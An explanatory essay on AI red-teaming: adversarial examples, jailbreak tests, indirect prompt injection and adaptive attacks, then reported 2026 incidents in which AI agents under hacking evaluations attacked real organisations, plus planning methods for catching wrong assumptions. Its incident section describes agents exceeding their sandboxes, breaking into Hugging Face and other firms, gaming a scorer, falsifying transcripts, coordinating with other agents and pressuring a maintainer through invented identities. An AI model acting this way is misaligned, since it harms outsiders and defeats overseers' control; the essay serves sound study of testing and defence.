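| An ordinary appearance | A banned visitor wears a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| A working payload | A criminal rewrites malware so that a detector misses it |
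| Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate has no reason to hide the cropping, because his viewers want the boxing match and will put up with a worse picture.

Researchers often justified studying small-perturbation attacks with the example of someone who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so a car's designers have to make it safe when a sign is missing. If training the car's classifier to resist invisible changes made it worse at reading ordinary signs, the car would be less safe, and the easier attacks would still be available.

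The measure of a change's size is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest change possible under the measure, but a viewer would hardly see it.

Gilmer and colleagues criticised research that claimed to improve security. They accepted that there could be other good reasons to study small changes, such as learning how classifiers work. They asked security researchers to give at least one realistic example of an attacker for each set of rules they studied.

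In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data from its detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a smaller group of these pages by hand and found that the attackers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

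This evidence has gaps. The 9,000 pages were those the detector was unsure about, so a page that had fooled it completely might not have been among them. Victims also rarely learn how an attacker designed a malicious file. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded in a 2023 presentation that they could not prove the claim in their title. Later evidence has not contradicted them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. An outsider usually cannot see the detector's inner workings or test inputs on it, but can try simple changes without doing either.

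Attackers also have reason to prefer simple attacks, which take less time and money. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, teams tried to use as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Yet none of the research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed counted human effort among the resources an attack requires, and only three gave any cost in dollars.

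Meanwhile, many organisations had no defences at all. In his talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Hyrum Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years. But almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey had said they were not equipped to protect their models.

### Tests of what a model will say

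After language models arrived, most researchers turned to studying jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. In a typical test, researchers send a model a list of forbidden requests, disguised in various ways, and count how often it complies.

Such tests are harder to define and score than the attack on pictures. A classifier that calls a cat a dog is plainly wrong, but people can disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful. There is also no natural equivalent of ε, since an attacker may write anything. Rando and colleagues say that a second language model usually judges the answers. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless or harmless. A developer can also get a near-perfect score by using a filter similar to the judge, because the filter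 blocks the answers the judge would mark as harmful and misses the same harmful answers the judge misses.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that the field should return to simpler problems, and warns that AI judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Simpler objectives would make it easier to tell whether defences are improving. But the attack on pictures was simple and measurable, which is largely why researchers kept studying it after others had questioned its realism.

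Red teams that run jailbreak tests also assume that the attacker wants forbidden text. Sinha and colleagues report the criticism that jailbreak researchers often fail to check whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search. If he could, blocking the jailbreak does little to stop him. Many other attackers instead want a company's customer records, or control of a tool that the model can use.

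### Testing models and testing whole systems

A language model in a commercial product is connected to other software. An assistant for office workers may include the model, a filter, a database of documents, and tools that send email or edit files. An attacker can target any of these parts, or the people who use them.

Sinha and colleagues compared 69 papers on conventional cyber red-teaming with 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the conventional red teams attacked an AI component. All of the AI red teams did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weak points or breaking into its ordinary software. Companies do not publish everything their red teams do, so the division may be smaller in practice than the papers suggest. Even so, a product could pass tests by both kinds of team and still have a weakness where the model connects to the other software.

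Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of team to merge, since an attacker can exploit weaknesses in the AI or elsewhere. Others object that AI is different enough to need its own institutions, and that adopting the habits of computer security would give a young field the wrong structure. Both views can be partly right. An engineer can usually fix a software bug with a small change to the code, while many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. This is a reason to report and repair the two kinds of weakness differently, but it does not justify having separate teams look for them.

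Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that a red team should start before anyone builds the product. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want the red team to question each one. At inception, for example, it would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. A team that receives a finished chatbot has no chance to ask this. They admit that their approach requires much more coordination inside a company, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI.

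Microsoft's experience gives more practical support for testing whole systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by the company's AI red team. In one, the team found that an AI service for processing videos used an outdated version of a common video program. An attacker could have reached the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The weakness did not involve the model, so testing only the model would not have found it.

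The team also found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests when they were typed but often complied when the same requests appeared as text in an image. Its developers had apparently defended it better against typed requests than against those in images. The team tests for harm without an attacker as well, for instance by playing a distressed user in long conversations. A jailbreak test would miss bad advice to such a user, who is not trying to get round any rule.

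Microsoft wrote about its own team and chose which cases to publish, so the paper cannot show how common each weakness is, but it shows that a competent team finds serious weaknesses outside the model when it looks for them.

### How a team picks its targets

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that a red team first ask what harm the product could do where people will use it, and then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause that harm. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' medical records, and the medical product clearly deserves more attention. The team should also consider what the model can do. A small model that cannot read a certain code will not follow instructions written in it, so testing that attack would waste time.

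In practice, several other things influence the choice.

| What guides the choice | Attacks it favours | Attacks it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | Those that somebody noticed and reported | New attacks, and successful ones that nobody detected |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques from documented cases | Techniques known mainly from research |
| OWASP's list for language models | Common weaknesses in applications | Other kinds of AI, and differences between attackers |
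| The recruits' expertise | What they already know how to do | Attacks that need other languages or professions |
| The time allowed | Single messages and quick tricks | Long conversations and patient insiders |
| Automatic scoring | Harm that a program can recognise | Harm that only a specialist can judge |
| The client's scope | The product or part named in the contract | Suppliers, neighbouring systems and staff |

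MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage, and by technique, meaning how they do it. Microsoft's team labels its own attacks with ATLAS categories whenever it can, which lets other teams compare results. ATLAS is useful because it is tied to real cases, but this also makes it slow to include attacks that have appeared only in laboratories. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared ATLAS with their own list in June 2025, it had no entry for several attacks, including adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to make it behave badly. This omission matters for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

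OWASP, an international organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 list includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and weaknesses in the supply chain. Kiribuchi and colleagues find it clear and practical but note that it gives little insight into attackers' abilities. A small company can use the list to check its chatbot in a week. This check does not replace a threat model, because the list does not cover who would attack that company or why.

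The choice of recruits matters because people look for what they understand. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employees who did red-teaming had limited knowledge of linguistics, law, history and ethics. They also note that most testing is in English. Microsoft tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the safety training. All four languages have plenty of written material, however, and the team did not assume the result would hold for less common ones.

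Automatic scoring strongly influences which attacks red teams choose because it takes so little effort. Microsoft's PyRIT tool generates attacks, sends them and scores the replies, so a small team can try far more attacks than it could by hand. The scoring works well for hate speech but less well for medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team needs specialists. A manager who wants many results quickly will get them mostly from subjects that a program can score.

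The last limit on a red team's choice of attacks is the scope it agrees with the client. Their rules of engagement also cover the methods allowed and legal protection for the testers. These rules are necessary because a red team that broke into a supplier's computers without permission could commit a crime and cause losses. But they exclude some routes that a criminal would use. For example, if the client leaves staff out of the scope, the red team will not test whether an employee might sell a password.

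Each of these habits is reasonable, but together they can produce a long report about a narrow range of attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) uses the phrase "security theater" for presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk. A client can guard against a narrow report by asking for a list of the attacks the team considered but did not try, with the reason for each. For example, if the team skipped attacks in Hindi because none of its members speak the language, the client can hire someone who does.

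### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection shows how quickly a minor entry on these lists can become a major one. The user is the attacker in an ordinary jailbreak, but in an indirect prompt injection someone else hides instructions in material that the AI system will read for the user, who may be the victim.

The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its material as a single stream of text. Suppose a worker asks an assistant to summarise her email. The assistant's software gives the model the developer's instructions, her request and the messages in her inbox as one text. If a message contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an old problem in computer security, in which an attacker tricks a computer into running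 data as part of a program. Programmers largely escaped that problem only when they switched to programming languages that prevent it. Nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from material in a language model.

Indirect prompt injection hardly mattered while chatbots only answered their users, because they read no outside material where an attacker could hide instructions. That changed in February 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat, which could read web pages. The same month, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the attack in a paper and demonstrated it on real applications. Developers then connected models to email, files and tools, so an attacker could do more than spoil an answer. By 2025, OWASP had put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks, and NIST had given the indirect form its own entry in its catalogue of attacks. Microsoft's red team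 has used the attack in many operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data.

In one well-documented case, the attackers were an unexpected group: researchers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions for AI tools to give favourable reviews in 17 unpublished research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were hidden in text that human readers would not notice. One professor defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. It is unclear whether the instructions changed any reviews.

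A threat model that listed only criminals and foreign spies would have missed these authors, who had no special technical skill and wanted only a good review. Testing the reviewing tool by typing forbidden requests into it would also have missed them, because they never used the tool themselves and only had to submit a paper in the usual way.

Developers can make the attack harder by training models to prioritise their own instructions and by filtering incoming material. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that such measures reduce the risk but cannot remove it. They advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted material may produce any output and reveal any private information it has received. The safest response is therefore to limit what the assistant can reach. An assistant that reads messages from strangers is less useful if it cannot send anything outside the company, but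 hidden instructions can then do much less harm.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A team that has chosen the right kind of attack can still test a defence badly. Many developers use a fixed collection of known attacks, which takes little effort and is easy to repeat. But a real attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They used methods in which a program or a person proposes an attack, checks how close it came to succeeding, keeps the most promising versions and tries again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

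Two of the defences try to keep a model's attention on what its user asked for, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside material. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set succeeded against them, but more than 95% succeeded when the attacks were adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario they attempted. The researchers tried gradient-based attacks too, but found them unreliable on text and generally recommend other methods. Apruzzese and colleagues had already argued that real attackers tend not to use gradients.

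Developers may also mistake blocking one known attack for a general defence. Williams-King and colleagues note that from September 2022 to July 2024, a single short phrase could make OpenAI's leading models disregard a developer's instructions. A developer who blocks one wording will do very well in tests of that wording, but the model may still be just as vulnerable to others.

The experiment by Nasr and colleagues has limits. They gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also tested each defence alone, while a company may use several together. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

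Much depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try 300 times has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes his account after ten failures, and he cannot open another, his chance falls to about 10%. Facebook's spam detection relies partly on this effect, because its first layers block people who try many messages quickly. But closing accounts does not stop someone who sends a hidden instruction to 10,000 inboxes. At the same 1% rate, he would reach about 100 victims with one attempt at each. An attacker who learns from his failures would do better in both cases, so these figures are closer to the least a defender should expect.

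A fixed test is still useful for checking whether a change to a model has brought back an earlier weakness, and for comparing two versions fairly. But it is poor evidence of how well a model will withstand a new attacker, who may study the model closely and design attacks that the test does not include.

### Attacks that nobody has used yet

If red teams followed the critics too closely, they would try each new attack only after criminals had used it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical threats, but prefer those that resemble real situations. Sinha and colleagues also allow speculative threat models, provided that the red team makes them complete and realistic.

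Indirect prompt injection supports this view. Greshake and colleagues described it when few applications were open to it, and later researchers knew what to look for. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. By emailing a worker, an attacker could have made the assistant leak her company's data without her clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Five months before the disclosure, Microsoft's own red team had published a similar example involving an assistant that summarises email.

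Finding a weakness early helps only if the right people act on it. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the weakness. Google later released models that had the same weakness.

Testing a speculative attack also takes much less work than defending against one. A few researchers can spend a month testing a strange attack and lose only that time if it fails. A company that builds a defence against it may have to slow down its product, accept more mistakes and maintain the defence for years. Research on small changes to images taught people a good deal about how classifiers fail, but Gilmer and colleagues objected when other researchers then proposed dozens of defences without naming anyone who would attack that way.

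## When the system under test became the attacker

Red teams usually treat an AI system as something to attack or as a tool an attacker might use. Until the summer of 2026, developers made the same assumption when they tested hacking ability. They put an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, into a test environment and gave it a target to break into. They used the score to estimate what a criminal or a foreign state might later do with the model. Few testers expected the test itself to put outsiders at risk.

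Between 21 July and 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations or people. OpenAI's agents broke through restrictions in the company's own test environment. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran tests for several developers with an internet connection that should have been closed. AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

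| | OpenAI's own tests | Irregular's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Restricted | Closed on paper, open in fact | Open |
| What the testers assumed | The restrictions would hold | There was no connection | Agents would use the internet only to fetch tools |
| First to notice the attack | Hugging Face, within days | Anthropic, about three months after its earliest case | AISI's security team, within three days |

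### Why the agents had fewer safeguards

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Developers switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests because they want to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic accepts in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

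Without the filters, containment therefore depends much more on the test environment. Suppose the environment fails in one run out of 1,000, and the usual safeguards miss one dangerous action in 100. If the two failures are independent, an attack gets out in one run in 100,000 with the safeguards on and in one run in 1,000 with them off.

OpenAI had built its controls to stop uncontrolled traffic to the internet, block prohibited sites and log each model's network activity. OpenAI's technical report says these controls balanced security against usefulness, given the company's understanding of the threat at the time. For example, the environment could not be completely closed because some agents needed to install software. Anthropic describes a different reason for feeling safe, which is that a test with only fictional targets contains nothing real to damage. This reasoning covers the targets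 but not whatever else the agent can reach.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack to be highly persistent.

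OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and from 8 July they also reached the internet. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

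The agents seem to have been looking for information about the test's automatic scorer. They could already produce the flags by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

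Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data to a public page and broke into an application that another company's customer was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

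Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, describing the attacker as an autonomous AI system. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its network. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

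OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that the service had been taken over. They cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. The repair dealt with the flaws responders had found, but the same kind of agent was soon looking for new ones.

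Wijk and colleagues could not check everything. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential material, although they report that the text notes any removal important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates, but OpenAI and Hugging Face also describe the main events in their own accounts.

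### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and all three involved Irregular's test environment. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

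In the first case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs the model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software repository. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third case, a model Anthropic had built for internal research scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

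The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Without the review, these break-ins might have gone undetected for much longer.

OpenAI reported a similar case on 4 August. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how an OpenAI model in a test by Irregular attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. Meta reported another case on 6 August. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, and The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had also altered the victim's internal systems.

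Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in one test scenario. In an earlier statement, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a closed environment. Google is also a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, so an error at one small company could affect tests for four of the largest developers. The Next Web (2026) called this a single point of failure. That description fits the Irregular cases but not the attack on Hugging Face, which the article also counted although it came from OpenAI's own environment.

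### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access because a human attacker would have it, and isolated them from its other computers. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and were directed at real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left messages offering to work with other agents, some of which later used accounts it had created.

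AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no lasting harm to outsiders, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful. The isolation protecting AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break it, but the agents were contacting strangers through a connection AISI had opened for them.

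Part of the cause was a badly written task, which in some runs led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

### What the denominators show

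Anthropic found its three cases among 141,006 runs. The cases involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company and count as one case. The table compares this with AISI's figures. The rows for individual models follow from AISI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went out of bounds in a single run.

| Tests | Runs | Runs with an attack on outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
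| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The first figure, about one in 23,500 attempts, shows that attacks on outsiders were very rare across Anthropic's hacking tests as a whole, but it can't be taken as the rate for a Claude model with an open connection and a difficult task. Anthropic selected runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but did not report in how many of them the model got stuck and had reason to look elsewhere. If there were 600 such runs, the rate among them would be 1%, and if there were 60,000 it would be 0.01%. The review also covered many tests and several generations of models, including weaker ones that might not have managed an attack at all.

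AISI's 8% has the opposite weakness, because it comes from one exercise with the internet open, filters off and, in some runs, faulty instructions. The runs were not independent, since some agents found what earlier ones had left behind. A different mix of models would also have changed the figure a great deal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results from such tests are very difficult to generalise beyond the settings in which they were obtained.

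A rate per agent is even less useful when agents can work together. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the message board. But more than half of those that did went on to attack Hugging Face, using credentials and methods that a few agents had found. A serious incident depended on whether any agent in the group found a way out, much as an attacker with 300 attempts needs only one to succeed.

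### Misconfiguration or a wrong threat model

Anthropic regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had orders to attack and no stated limits on where to look. They were also told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they at first assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. A simple check of the connection would have prevented all three cases.

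It explains less about what the models did once they had evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that this was its newest model but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

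Some commentators extended the misconfiguration argument to OpenAI. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that the Hugging Face attack would have gone very differently in a properly configured environment. Better barriers would certainly have helped, but OpenAI had tested its environment, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Many of the agents also recognised that they were attacking a real company without permission, and a few refused to take part for that reason. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is evidence against malice, but a company has to replace stolen passwords whatever the attacker's intent.

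The rough test of imagining each defence at twice its size separates the cases fairly well. A second barrier, or even one more check, would probably have stopped the attacks from Irregular's environment. A stronger barrier around AISI's own computers would not have protected the maintainer of the software project. AISI had the wrong threat model, because it protected its own systems from the agents and did not plan for what they might do to other people. OpenAI's case falls in between. OpenAI did try to control traffic leaving the environment, unlike the American air defence of 2001, which watched for attackers from abroad. But it planned for separate agents with limited abilities and instead faced a group that shared its discoveries.

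Others might reply that testers should expect this when they give capable agents an attack to carry out, remove the filters and set tasks that may be impossible. This is the most convincing explanation of why the incidents happened close together, but it does not make them unavoidable. Testers can monitor a model without spoiling the measurement, as a filter that blocks attacks would. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and ran them on much of its other work but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate somewhat flatters OpenAI, because it has improved its monitoring since July and its staff had let the test continue after the alert in June.

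### What people had written before July 2026

The basic behaviour was well known. In its report, OpenAI traces reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend, to work from a decade earlier. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. That figure comes from a machine-generated summary, which is weak evidence for the exact number.

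OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model described a small precedent in a hacking test. The target of a capture-the-flag task had failed to start, and the model found a fault in the test's infrastructure and used it to get the flag. It treated the equipment around the test as part of the problem to solve, though it did not reach any outside organisation.

Planners had also considered AI systems as possible attackers. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers had proposed treating a misaligned model as an untrusted insider. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had listed models' abilities to act semi-autonomously online, copy themselves and deceive people among its subjects for testing. But an institute can measure a model's ability to deceive without planning for the model to deceive someone during the test.

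The claim of surprise is only partly convincing. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour, and nobody seems to have predicted 700 agents joining one attack. But AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as the models improved. French planners similarly failed to revise their estimate for the Ardennes after an exercise had contradicted it. OpenAI had less excuse by July, because it had seen its own agents break the rules in May and June. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to do what its developers intend, as of security.

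### How testing changed

OpenAI shut down the model family behind the attack and locked away its weights. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the staff who saw no need to stop on 27 June would have had to justify continuing. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken, and designing its environments on the assumption that agents may take over any single part.

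Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of its tests and closer checks on outside suppliers. It also concluded that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. METR began a review of its cases, and both companies agreed to admit independent evaluators. Irregular corrected its fault, notified those affected and, according to SC Media, began rechecking its environments and documenting how it sets them up.

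AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and resumed most of its testing at the end of September. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during each run and changed how it designs tests. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test. Previously, they allowed it by default in exercises of this kind. By October AISI was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

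These measures make the tests safer but may also make them less realistic. Testing an agent without internet access cannot reveal everything a criminal could use it to do, and an agent that recognises the controls may behave better than it would elsewhere. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), published in late November, discusses an Anthropic test that tempts agents to step outside their limits. By this second-hand account, between 0.6% and 1.6% of them used outside data in a forbidden way, and explicit rules and a means of reporting problems reduced misbehaviour. Anthropic apparently cautioned that newer models might be more careful because they suspected a test. The same suspicion had the opposite effect on Mythos 5 in the Irregular case, when it decided that the real internet was a simulation and went ahead with its attack.

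## Finding a wrong assumption before the attack

In most of these cases someone could have questioned the wrong assumption before the attack, and in several cases someone did. Planners have four main ways to look for wrong assumptions. They can order a colleague to argue against the plan, let an opponent play against it, write down what it depends on, or imagine that it has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein calls the last of these a pre-mortem.

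| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned dissent | The accepted view, and someone ordered to dispute it | The best case for a different view | Colleagues discount an argument that its author had orders to make |
| Free-play war game | The plan, umpires, and an opponent who may do anything the real enemy could | Moves that beat the plan | The rules are wrong, or the organisers forbid the moves that work |
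| Listing assumptions | The plan, and the question of what must be true for it to work | Conditions to check or watch | People leave out what they take for granted |
| Pre-mortem | The plan, and the announcement that it has failed | Possible reasons for the failure | The reasons may be wrong, or nobody acts on them |

James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation turned the listing of assumptions into a full procedure for the US Army. The planner marks each assumption whose failure would force a major change of plan, then each one that events could overturn while the plan is in use. An assumption with both marks needs a signpost, which is a visible sign that it is starting to fail, and a hedge, which is a preparation in case it does. The British assumption that a fleet would reach Singapore within 70 days would have received both marks. The growing danger of war in Europe was a signpost,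 and high-explosive shells for the coastal guns would have been a hedge.

Writing down an assumption lets other people challenge it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety argument for an AI agent that writes code. The argument states that it assumes people in the workspace will follow the rules, and it puts deliberate misuse out of scope. Stating this does not stop a dishonest employee, but it lets a reviewer ask who would stop one.

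### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to dispute the assessments of its own research department. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be so".

Four times in the weeks before 7 October 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred, according to a Channel 12 report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also spoke at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on 27 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were normalising relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

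This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had a strong reason to stress his foresight, but other people had received the notes and could contradict him. As reported, he disputed officers' beliefs about Hamas's intentions but not their low estimate of its ability to cross the border. A commander who accepted his argument might still have prepared for rockets rather than a border crossing.

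His superiors did not change their assessment. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the army had cut the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by 2023. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post blames the unit's place in the hierarchy. The unit answered to the head of military intelligence, so its officers depended on him for promotion while criticising his assessments.

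Even a stronger unit would have had a credibility problem. In 2008 the unit's head acknowledged that its contrary assessments had seldom been right, which is to be expected. If the research department is right nine times in ten, someone who always argues the opposite will be wrong nine times in ten, and busy readers will learn to skip his notes.

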